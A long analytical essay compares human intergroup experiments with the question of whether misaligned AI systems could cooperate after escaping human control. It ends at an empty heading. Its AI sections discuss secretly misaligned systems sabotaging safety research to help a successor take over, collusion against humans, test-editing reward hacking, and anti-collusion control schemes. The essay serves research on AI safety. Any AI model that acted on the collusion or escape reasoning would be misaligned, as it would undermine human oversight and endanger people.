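Psychologists can assign people to groups at random, which researchers who study states cannot do with governments. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys, aged about eleven, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. They chose similar boys who had not met before, all white, Protestant and from stable middle-class homes. For about a week, two groups of eleven lived apart, developed their own habits and took the names Rattlers and Eagles.

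The staff then set up a tournament in which only one group could win the medals and pocketknives. The boys burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination* (2016) describes the result as significant prejudice against the other group and favouritism towards their own. Eating and watching films together did not help, and some meals turned into food fights.

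In the last stage, the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The boys had to find a fault in the camp's water supply, pool their money to hire a film, and pull a stalled truck with a rope. Hostility fell over several days. The share of Rattlers' named friends who were Eagles rose from about 6% after the tournament to about 36% by the end. The share of Eagles' named friends who were Rattlers rose from about 8% to 23%.

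In a 1949 camp study, Sherif reduced hostility between two groups by giving them a common enemy, a team from outside that they played against together. He disliked this method because it widened the conflict instead of ending it. His 1954 tasks are some of the best experimental evidence that common problems can reconcile hostile groups without a common enemy. The tasks were not entirely free of enemies, however, because the staff blamed the water failure on vandals.

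Critics doubt that the boys' behaviour was as spontaneous as Sherif implied. Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the camp contained a third and more powerful group, the adults who ran it. Gina Perry's archival study *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes a 1953 attempt that Sherif abandoned, in which the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff secretly damaged one group's property to provoke a feud, the boys worked out who was responsible and refused to turn on each other. Competition for prizes thus did not reliably produce hostility. Earlier friendship may have protected these boys, or they may have united against the staff.

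The Robbers Cave experiment also covered only one pair of groups, and it ended when the boys went home. Nobody tested whether the new friendships would have survived another tournament.

### Groups with almost nothing in common

Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour their own group. In experiments published in 1970, schoolboys in Bristol estimated the number of dots on a screen or said which of two abstract paintings they preferred. The researchers then assigned each boy to a group at random, but told him that the assignment was based on his answers. Each boy divided points, worth a small amount of money, between two others whom he knew only by a number and a group. He could not give any to himself. Psychologists call this the minimal-group method, and it is simple enough that researchers have since used it on AI agents.

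Most boys gave more to members of their own group. In one set of options, a boy could give the insider 19 points and the outsider 25, give both 13, or give the insider 7 and the outsider 1. Boys often accepted fewer points for the insider to keep the outsider from getting more.

Researchers have replicated the basic finding many times but disagree about its cause. In Tajfel's design, each boy's earnings depended on what the others gave him, so he might have favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and two colleagues tested this in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993) by paying some participants a fixed sum that they knew nobody else could change. Those participants no longer favoured their own group.

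Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled the experiments on cooperation in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014). People cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium difference. If one person is dealing with an insider and another with an outsider, the first will cooperate more about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference.

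The gap was larger when the other person could affect the outcome. It was 0.42 in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each person's result depends on what both do, and 0.19 in games where one person decides how much to give away. It was also larger when both players knew which groups they belonged to than when only one did. For the worked model of two former allies, 0.19 is the better guide to how much more people value an insider's payoff, because a person giving money away does not need to predict what anyone else will do. Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from confidence that an insider will cooperate too.

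Deutsch defines a security community by its members' expectations, so it matters that a common label can raise confidence even among people who care little for each other. But that confidence is only as reliable as the expectation behind it, and a few betrayals by insiders could destroy it. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue that identification with a group is more likely a consequence of cooperation than its cause. This fits Sean Shore's account of the United States and Canada, in which the border lost its defences before a common identity developed.

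People can cooperate without sharing a group. In *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) found that people trusted and cooperated more with insiders, but that concern for reputation increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders. A later study by Romano and others, covering 42 countries, found that people nearly everywhere cooperated more with their compatriots than with foreigners. This result is awkward for a community of states, because the favouritism applies most clearly within each member state.

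### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

A person who gives more to an insider than to an outsider may want to help the insider or hurt the outsider. Psychologists call these motives in-group love and out-group hate, although neither needs to involve much feeling. The options in Tajfel's experiments often made it impossible to tell which motive a person had, because a gain for the insider relative to the outsider served both.

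*"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduces a game that separates the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm another. Two groups of three people play, and each person gets tokens worth 2 units each, which they may keep or put into either of two pools. A token in the peaceful pool pays 1 unit to every member of the player's own group, including the player. A token in the hostile pool pays the same but also takes 1 unit from every member of the other group. Since both pools help the player's own group equally, anyone who chooses the hostile one must want to hurt the other group or get ahead of it.

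The players put almost all their contributions into the peaceful pool. When group members could talk among themselves first, they contributed more to the peaceful pool but not to the hostile one. In a comparison game that offered only the hostile pool, players did contribute to it. Someone who saw only that game could easily have concluded that the groups hated each other, when most members only wanted to help their own side and had no other way to do so.

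In *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" in Repeated Interaction Between Groups* (2012), Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein had groups play the game over many rounds, some of them after a period of heightened conflict. Players still strongly preferred to help their own group peacefully. The experiments pooled by Balliet and colleagues also suggest that people cooperate more with insiders because they favour their own group, not because they are hostile to outsiders.

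In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) studied football fans and supporters of political parties, because strangers in a laboratory have no history with each other. Hostility played a larger part when people could express it by withholding help from outsiders, especially between bitter rivals, than when they had to do outsiders harm. In *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup*, members of groups that shared moral beliefs favoured each other more than members of other groups did, but were no more hostile to outsiders. This is mildly reassuring about communities built on common values, although nobody in these experiments belonged to a movement that demanded obedience from everyone else.

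These results support Bellamy's conclusion that a security community need not become a fortress, but a common threat may also play a part. Weisel and Zultan recount a 1994 experiment in which Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef found that people cooperated with their own group about twice as much when it was in conflict with another group. People still cooperated to some extent without the conflict, but former allies who judge their friendship by how well they worked together during a war probably overestimate it.

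### Survey experiments about war

Experiments with points and tokens are far removed from military conflict, so some researchers have asked people directly about military threats. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) compares the realist view that threat depends on relative power with the constructivist view that a shared identity reduces it. The study varied relative power and shared identity in descriptions of another country. Participants felt more threatened when their own side was weaker and less threatened when the two countries shared an identity, and weakness mattered less where the identity was shared. Risse-Kappen's account of why Western Europeans did not fear the United States depends on this interaction between power and identity. However, the participants knew only what the researchers had told them, whereas a real government has to decide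 whether a claim of common identity is sincere.

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, described a country that would soon have its first nuclear bomb and asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would support a strike on its nuclear sites. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, and separately whether it was an ally and a major trading partner. Calling it a democracy lowered support for a strike by about 13 percentage points in Britain and 11 in the United States. It also led people to see the country as less of a threat and to object more strongly to an attack on moral grounds, but changed their estimates of the cost and the chance of success much less.

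We would expect this moral objection if citizens of democracies felt they belonged together. But about a fifth of British respondents and more than a third of Americans still supported bombing a democracy that had not attacked them. If two allied governments could each count on that much support for a surprise strike, neither would have much reason to consider the peace dependable.

In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey showed that people who read that a country is a democracy also tend to assume that it is richer, more Western or more friendly. Part of the effect of the word "democracy" may therefore come from those assumptions.

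Mark Bell and Kai Quek ran a similar survey in China for *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2017) and found the same reluctance to use force against democracies. Chinese citizens do not live in a democracy, so a feeling of common membership is unlikely to explain their answers. They may regard democracies as less dangerous. In another survey, the difference among Chinese respondents disappeared once researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the use of force, so the result may not be very stable.

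### Why insiders get along in the laboratory but not always at the border

In the laboratory, a common label increases cooperation, but among states a common language or ethnic group goes with more disputes. The most likely reason for the difference is that the experimenters gave insiders nothing to fight over. States with the same main language often compete to lead their group or claim each other's land, while members of a dot-estimating group have no such quarrels. At Robbers Cave, 22 boys carefully matched for similarity still fought once there was a prize that only half of them could win.

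Similarity has limited effects in both the experiments and the statistical studies. People in laboratory experiments favour their own group most when they have reason to expect other members to return the favour, and pairs of states that share a culture are peaceful only in some groupings. Neither finding suggests that hostility to an outsider is necessary for peace between members.

How far the laboratory results apply to armed powers depends partly on what people had at stake. In Halevy's game, a player who puts a token in the peaceful pool gives up 1 unit overall so that two partners gain 1 each. A player who expected nothing back would do this only if they valued each partner's unit at least half as much as their own. This happens to be the threshold at which the two victors in the worked model begin to have a reason to wait. People who meet this threshold when a few coins are at stake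 may not meet it when their country could lose a province. An experimenter also enforced the rules, and no player could gain by disabling the others before they chose. The advantage of striking first can decide whether armed states stay at peace, and almost none of these experiments included such an advantage.

Tim Wildschut and colleagues, in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), reviewed 130 comparisons of how pairs of individuals and pairs of groups played games that mixed common and opposed interests. Groups were generally more competitive, partly because members expected the other group to be greedy and partly because they could share the blame for their own greed. Governments also act as groups, so an experiment in which two strangers trust each other because they wear the same colour may overestimate how much two cabinets would trust each other, even if every minister felt the same attachment.

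## Arguments over whether AI systems with different goals could form such a community

There is no case to study, so the debate about how AI systems would live together after escaping human control consists of arguments, many of them in online essays and comments. Deutsch's three conditions for a pluralistic security community are a useful starting point: the systems would need compatible values, the ability to respond to one another without violence, and the ability to predict what the others would do.

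### Deutsch's conditions applied to AI systems

Similar training could most directly help AI systems predict one another. Two language models that learned from much the same text by much the same methods may reason alike, so each could estimate what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an undated proposal, argues that one system more capable than people may understand another because it knows that they had similar training "and so probably think in similar ways". But neither system would have any experience of a world without human control, where it would most need to predict the other.

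Responsiveness depends more on how people run the systems than on how they train them. Two systems with an open channel could exchange thousands of messages in the time a foreign ministry takes to draft one. But a developer can instead run a system as a service that answers a single request and keeps no memory of it. A reader's comment on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a system that checks a hospital patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, with no record of the patient. Such a system could not receive another system's complaint or change its plans in response.

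Knowing that two AI systems were trained similarly tells us least about their values. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that training on outward behaviour specifies goals very imprecisely, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour. For example, two coding assistants might both write programs that pass every test, one because it wants the programs to work and the other because it wants high marks. They would behave alike until they could edit the tests, which would let the second get high marks for programs that don't work.

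Different goals are not necessarily incompatible in Deutsch's sense. *Agenda*, a plan for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, describes a hypothetical system that enjoys swearing at users. Its developers did not want that, but they and the system could probably find an arrangement acceptable to both. A second system that only wanted to prove theorems would not be in conflict with the first. Conflict is much more likely between systems that each want as much energy and computing power as they can get.

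In the two-ally model, peace is easier to keep when each side would be nearly satisfied with part of the prize. Suppose half the prize gives each side 95% of the satisfaction it would get from all of it. If both wait, each now gets 0.95, while a lone striker still gets 0.7. Each side then does better by waiting if the other waits, even if neither cares about the other at all, and each needs to be only about 55% confident that the other will wait. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) considers systems whose values would be mostly satisfied by a millionth of the universe's resources, and two such systems would have little to fight over. It is harder to say whether systems with unlimited wants could keep the peace.

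### Trust from common training

Hardly anyone fully defends the claim that common training would let AI systems trust one another. Parts of the claim appear mostly in work by people who want to prevent such trust. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), for example, lists similarity, such as shared histories and objectives, among the conditions that help AI systems collude.

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks why one misaligned AI system would help another gain power. It imagines CoCo-Q, a system that automates software engineering at an AI company in 2028. CoCo-Q is secretly misaligned but too weak to take over, so it quietly sabotages safety research, and its successor, CoCo-R, later takes over. CoCo-Q has a reason to want this if CoCo-R will have similar goals. The paper treats this similarity as doubtful if training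 in effect draws a system's goals at random from the many consistent with good performance.

Two readers who commented on *Making deals with early schemers* thought the goals that training produces might not be so random. One pointed out that CoCo-Q's existence would show that this kind of training can produce its goals, which makes them more likely in CoCo-R. The other thought it depended on the goal. A system that wants to harvest energy so that it can answer as many queries as possible may infer that the next model will want much the same, because it is trained for the same work. A system that wants every chimpanzee to have six fingers on its right hand and four on its left has no such reason to expect the next model to share its goal. If the second reader is right, shared training produces shared goals mainly when the task itself encourages them.

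Even then, each system would need to know that the other shared its goals. In the two-ally model, an ally that gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.6 needs to be 75% confident that the other will wait. Redwood Research expects many misaligned systems to be unsure what they would value after reflection, and a system that is unsure of its own goals has a poor basis for guessing another's. One reader disagreed, arguing that a system might believe all minds like its own would reach the same values after enough thought. Some people believe this about humanity, but the belief has not made them noticeably more willing to disarm.

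### When identical copies are rivals

Some goals would prevent AI systems from forming a security community, however similar the systems were. Redwood Research says that self-regarding preferences "basically" rule out a successor whose goals serve its predecessor. In reply to a reader, it gave the example of an AI that wants certain inputs because they feel good. Its successor may want the same kind of inputs for itself, but doesn't want to supply them to anyone else. In the two-ally model, each ally with such preferences puts zero weight on the other's payoff.

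Whether AI systems with self-referential goals have the same goal depends largely on what "my" refers to. A hundred running copies of one model might each have the goal "my tasks should score highly". If "my" refers to the individual copy, each copy would gain by taking computing time from the other ninety-nine. If it refers to the model, all hundred copies have the same goal. If it refers to the whole model family, later versions share that goal too.

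Training may not settle which of the three versions of the goal a system has learned, because all three lead to the same behaviour if the copies' interests never conflict during training. The difference would appear only once the copies had escaped human control and could take machines from one another, so copies that had always worked together perfectly might then turn out to be rivals.

The best reply is that copies can cooperate without caring about each other, because they choose alike. In the worked model, this is enough if each copy counts its own choice as evidence of the other's and they are more than about 86% likely to make the same choice. Two identical programs with identical inputs should easily pass that mark. But their inputs would differ after a victory, when one copy might run in a well-defended data centre and another on a few rented machines. If both follow the rule "strike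 when you are the stronger", only the stronger copy attacks. They could avoid this by agreeing on a peaceful rule before they knew which of them would be stronger, but the stronger copy would then have to keep to the rule when it could gain by breaking it.

### Making later systems poor allies for earlier ones

If shared goals would lead an early AI system to help a later one, developers could try to make their goals differ. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests varying the random starting point of training, the network's design or the order of the data between generations. Developers would still try to give every generation the goals they intended. The variation is meant to make a second generation that turns out misaligned with humans misaligned with the first generation too.

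The document combines this with payment. An early system that cooperates would receive a large reward once humans had safely come through the transition to advanced AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is worth 0.1 to the system and that a takeover by a successor with its own goals is worth 1. Humans have an 80% chance of winning if the system works against them and 90% if it helps them. If it helps, it can expect 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. If it works against them, it can expect 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, so it works against them. Now suppose the successor's goals are so different that a takeover is worth only 0.2 to the early system. Helping humans is then worth 0.11 and working against them 0.04, so it helps.

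This calculation would change if the early system were certain that a victorious successor would give it a reward worth a further 0.4. Working against humans would then be worth 0.12, and the early system would choose that. Redwood Research thinks trades with a successor are generally less promising than a deal with humans, because the successor does not exist yet and the two systems cannot agree on anything in advance.

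It is less clear how to vary the goals. In the comments on *Making deals with early schemers*, one reader proposed regenerating all the data that shapes a model's persona, the character it presents to users, and changing every setting in that stage of training. A more expensive option is to switch to a structurally different method, perhaps another company's. Another reader suggested training one generation heavily on mathematics and then on fiction, and reversing the order for the next. Shuffling the data might not be enough, because the effects of random ordering could average out and leave every model with the same values.

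The stronger versions could be very costly. The reader who proposed changing the persona data thought these versions might even increase risk, because developers would have to adopt methods they did not yet understand well. He preferred to train some smaller, deliberately unusual systems that nobody would deploy, and to offer them deals in return for evidence of misalignment.

Varied training would achieve nothing in several cases. An assistant may acquire its goals from the job of assisting, regardless of the order of its training. A system with purely selfish goals would not have been a natural ally of its successor anyway. Two systems with different goals may still reason alike, so they might cooperate because they make similar choices. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* therefore suggests separately reducing the correlation between systems' decisions.

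The proposal would also make the systems more likely to fight each other if they escaped human control anyway. It deliberately lowers the weight that each system puts on another's success, which is one of the things that could keep them at peace. People would be accepting a worse outcome after a takeover in exchange for a lower chance of one. That is probably worth it for them, though a war between powerful AI systems could kill many bystanders.

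### Cooperation between systems with different goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that capable systems would not need similar goals to cooperate. In an online exchange with Drexler, he imagined twenty systems much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He saw "a certain hubris" in expecting to stop them from finding a way to do so. Each could model how the others think and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. Their goals could differ as long as they were not exact opposites. In his view, humans could not join because they cannot model the systems well enough to know whose promises to believe.

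Thane Ruthenis explains in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* why such systems might predict one another so well. Reasoners can be wrong in many ways, but there is only one reality to be right about, so they should become more alike as they get better at reasoning. A system that knows this can predict what the others will decide from its own decision. Ruthenis also considers a system that pretends to cooperate while planning a betrayal. If that plan were sound, every other system would find it too, and they would all end up worse off because none of them could cooperate, so a good reasoner would drop the plan.

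In the two-ally model, this would mean that the systems are almost certain to choose alike, so each chooses between 0.5 for peace and 0.4 for war. A causal decision theorist would reject that description of the choice. Another difficulty does not depend on decision theory. Ruthenis says the correct action depends on a system's goals and situation, and these would differ. Two perfect chess players reason equally well, but one may still attack while the other defends.

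Systems that could inspect each other's code would not have to rely on this argument, because each could check that the other would keep its word. However, a present-day model is mostly a vast array of numbers, and nobody can reliably read its goals from them. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligent systems would learn to do so. Each system would also have to be sure that the program it had inspected was the one controlling the other side's machines.

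Ruthenis thinks these mechanisms are unnecessary, because powerful enemies can bargain with each other faster than weaker parties can. In his illustration, a tribe tries to play two industrial nations against each other, but their diplomats soon see what it is doing, make each other better offers and divide its land. A reader objected that colonial powers competed fiercely, and that local peoples took sides among them with very different results. The historical record supports the reader's point about competition. Britain and France could communicate with each other much more easily than with most of the peoples they colonised, but they still fought repeated wars over North America and India.

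*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that systems with different values would have trouble making believable promises to each other, just as humans do to AI systems. Faster communication lets two parties make more offers, but doesn't by itself give either one a reason to believe the other's.

### Winning together and staying at peace

Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about cooperation against humans. One of his defenders in the exchange argued that two systems would both rather remove the humans and toss a coin for the universe than leave the humans time to switch both of them off. An opponent replied that any two systems that want to rebuild the universe in different ways will eventually fight, once one of them is strong enough to win without heavy losses. Both claims could be true, because the systems could cooperate until they had defeated the humans and fight each other afterward.

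In the worked model, whether two AI systems cooperate against humans may depend little on whether they expect peace with each other. Suppose that a joint attempt to escape human control succeeds half the time and that failure leaves both systems with nothing. If they expect to share the prize peacefully, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to each. If they are certain that they will fight over it, the attempt is still worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. They would therefore join forces even while preparing for war with each other, unless humans offered something better. Cooperation against humans would be very weak evidence about whether the same systems could form a security community.

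The coin toss has a similar problem. Once the coin has landed, the loser gets nothing if it keeps its promise and can expect at least 0.4 if it fights. The political scientist James Fearon identified this inability to commit as one reason rational governments go to war, and Redwood Research uses his analysis to explain why deals between humans and AI systems might fail. His analysis applies at least as strongly to deals among AI systems. An equal division that each side could defend would be easier to keep than a lottery, provided neither side grew much stronger afterwards.

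If AI systems with different goals could trust each other for long enough, they could build a single successor system that combined their goals, and there would no longer be separate members to keep at peace. Defeated humans might also remain enough of a threat to hold the victorious systems together, in which case the systems would still have a common enemy.

Yudkowsky and Ruthenis can answer that their argument also covers the aftermath. War wastes resources, so very capable systems should find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. That is a good reason to think such a settlement exists, but governments have had the same reason to avoid most of their wars, and some fought because neither side could trust the other to keep to a settlement. Superintelligent systems might solve that problem with verification methods that nobody has invented yet, but so far there is little evidence for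 or against the prediction that they would.

### Alliances across the human–AI line

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize (not the Barnett who wrote with Adler), doubts that AI systems would line up against people. He expects future conflicts to be mostly between AI systems, with humans on both sides. In his view, an AI that helped North Korea against the United States would be aligned with someone, and Americans would have an ordinary political problem with that person or group.

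Barnett also thinks that wars usually happen because institutions break down, and that agents with conflicting values can live together under law. European history offers some support for this. After long religious wars, governments gradually adopted rules of toleration that let Catholics and Protestants live side by side without agreeing about salvation. The peace between Norway and Sweden also owed a good deal to a tribunal and a neutral zone.

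Critics reply that institutions restrain a ruthless agent only while someone can enforce the rules. Most people who live under such rules also want to fit in with their neighbours, but an AI system might not. If no AI system cared about people, all of them could gain by rewriting the law at people's expense. One critic added that even the systems that stayed on the human side of a conflict might be misaligned and care little who won.

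Some of Barnett's allies expect a different split. A reader of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggested that partly aligned systems would gather around humanity, which they all value to some degree, and that the rest would form a looser coalition against them. This requires some systems to care about people. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that people might bargain for a tenth of the universe if developers could make one AI in ten good. But it argues that developers are nowhere near being able to do that, and that a thousand systems with a thousand slightly different strange goals would not help.

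Drexler reaches a conclusion similar to Barnett's, but his reason is that he thinks people can design systems so that collusion fails. He recommends using many systems with different knowledge and opposing jobs, so that some propose plans while others look for faults in them. The systems should have few ways to communicate and little chance to learn from repeated dealings. Any single critic could then expose a plot. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he repeated this argument and added that humans would choose among the plans. The two-ally model gives his argument some support, because an agreement among five parties is much more fragile than one between two.

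Drexler argues that he needs to describe only one workable arrangement to refute the claim that superintelligent systems will inevitably collude. This is logically correct, but developers need to know what is likely under the arrangements they will actually use, which are less reassuring. A few companies train models on overlapping text, run many copies of the same model and connect them to the internet. Drexler accepts that for some purposes people should treat several copies as a single source of information. Having many systems can also help plotters, since a revolt may succeed without all of them joining.

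His safeguards work only while humans control the channels, so we can't infer from them what the systems would do afterwards. Barnett's prediction is more relevant to that question. If it is right, the result would be several alliances, each including both people and AI systems, rather than a joint AI victory. Each alliance would then face the old problem of what to do once its enemy was gone.

### A community that includes people

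Language models learn mostly from human writing, so people partly share any culture that the models have in common. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests that models may inherit human ethical precepts, such as that it is wrong to deceive and disempower someone who has genuinely offered to cooperate. There is no obvious reason why a community based on that culture would include only AI systems.

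According to the same notes, a model might also pick up from people the precept that someone treated as property may deceive and plot against the owner. Human writing contains plenty of support for both precepts, along with many accounts of allies who turned on each other after a victory, including the Balkan League. Common culture did not stop Thailand and Cambodia from fighting, and there is no clear reason why it should do more to prevent conflict between a language model and its developer.

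*AI Co-operation and AI Alignment* (2026) asks whether AI systems could absorb cooperative habits strong enough to last after humans no longer threatened them. It notes that Liechtenstein, Vatican City and Nauru survive even though nuclear powers could destroy them immediately. Such cooperative habits would resemble those Pouliot describes among diplomats, who do not think of using force against a partner.

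Weak parties can also survive because the strong gain from leaving them alone. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple model to argue that even an acquisitive superintelligence would refrain from full predation under "surprisingly weak conditions". He draws partly on the economic idea that a ruler with a stake in everything a population produces loses by ruining it. Such restraint would not require a shared identity, but it would last only as long as people produced something the system wanted. *If Anyone Builds It* denies that they would. It argues that people will flourish permanently only if some AI system wants precisely that, because there will nearly always be a more efficient way to get anything else.

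Deutsch's other conditions are also harder to meet between people and AI systems than among AI systems. People cannot predict a superintelligent system by following its reasoning, or answer its messages at anything like its speed. But people have the advantage of holding power now. Wendt argued that a collective identity needs self-restraint from the start, and people are in a position to show it first.

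Redwood Research suggests that a foundation with independent trustees could hold money for an AI system that cooperates, and spend it as the system wishes so long as that does no harm. It also suggests that developers could adopt a rule against lying to a model whenever its instructions contain a marker that only the developers can produce.

An AI system would still have good reasons for doubt, because its developer controls nearly everything it sees and can erase its memory and run the same negotiation again. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* offers some reassurance, suggesting that a system capable of taking over would probably also be good at telling real evidence from fake, so honest behaviour by humans would reduce its doubts somewhat. A reader replied that a dangerous system might use the same ability to exploit the offer.

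Humans would also have to pay after they no longer needed the AIs' help. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* concedes that, once a takeover had been prevented, people might not want to spend resources on paperclips for the AIs that helped them. It gives several reasons to expect them to pay anyway, including that the cost would be tiny by then and that many of the people who made the promise would still be alive.

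## Measurements of how alike separately trained AI systems are

Whether AI systems could form a security community depends partly on how alike they are. Researchers have measured this by comparing models' internal workings, answers, mistakes and stated preferences. In the two-ally model, likeness mattered because it could raise r, the chance that both sides make the same choice. Almost all of these measurements bear on r, and very few on w, the weight each side puts on the other's payoff.

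### Why models may grow alike or apart

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's behaviour with example answers, ratings and computer-marked tasks.

Pretraining tends to make models alike because there is only one public web, and post-training methods are also similar across companies. Models also learn from one another's outputs. A developer may train a small model to imitate a larger one, or may accidentally collect training data from web pages that a chatbot wrote. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes the result as a lineage, a chain of models in which a trait can pass from one generation to the next.

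Post-training can also make models less alike, because companies reward different behaviour. Some write down principles that rank honesty, caution and helpfulness differently. An answer that scores well at a company building a tool for programmers might score badly at one building a companion that people enjoy talking to.

### Internal representations

A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of that input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that these representations become more alike as models improve, even between image models and text models. The evidence came from comparing the distances between representations within each model. If an image model's numbers for a photograph of a dog were closer to its numbers for a wolf than to its numbers for a car, a language model's numbers for descriptions of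 the three would tend to show the same pattern. The paper suggested that models were converging on a single statistical picture of reality.

Later work narrowed the claim. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to agreement, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction removed most of the rise in overall similarity with model size, but larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the way the correction was applied could have removed the trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

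Even complete convergence would show only that models describe the world alike. They could still come into conflict by wanting something that only one of them can have.

### Answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They compared the answers using a program that converts texts into numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases. The researchers could not establish the cause because companies keep their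 training details secret, but they mention shared data and training on other models' text as possibilities.

The comparison with random pairs makes the models look more alike than they are. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score as similar even if they contain different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of their similarity.

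Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, although the answers also contained 36 other comparisons, most of them rare. People might favour rivers too, but *Artificial Hivemind* included no human answers for comparison. Wenger and Kenett (2025) did compare models with people and found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do, as reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025).

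This likeness might help one system predict how another will describe a phone case, but that is weak evidence that it could predict the other's behaviour in a conflict. The likeness also depends partly on giving every model the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues made the answers more varied by changing the prompt, and two AI systems that had escaped human control would probably be in different situations and receive different information.

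### Shared mistakes

Any two good models will agree on most correct answers, so Kim and colleagues measured likeness using questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

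On the second leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 8 points higher when they had the same basic design. Accurate models also shared more mistakes than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%. They therefore agree on about 65% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, that is about 15 points above chance out of a possible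 35, which gives a score of about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions, which suggests that pretraining on the same text is not the only cause.

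Both studies probably overstate how alike the models' reasoning is. The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting, but some are more tempting than others. Many people who have never met would say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example. Also, if the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will answer correctly and be counted as sharing a mistake. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole trend. All the models they tested are now well over a year old, and the trend suggests but doesn't prove that newer ones share even more mistakes.

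Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. This resembles in-group favouritism, but shared mistakes can produce the same pattern. A judge that wrongly identifies Sydney as Australia's capital will mark that answer correct whichever model gives it.

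Shared mistakes could be dangerous for former allies. If two AI systems both misread a routine software update as an attack, both might respond with force. They would be less likely to make the same mistake if they had different blind spots. Shared blind spots are also a problem for Drexler's proposal to have different AI systems check one another, since a critic with the same blind spot as the planner will miss the fault.

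We can't infer the value of r from these studies, because choosing between answers to a science question is unlike choosing whether to attack. Even a very high r doesn't guarantee peace, since two systems that choose alike may both choose to attack.

### Stated preferences

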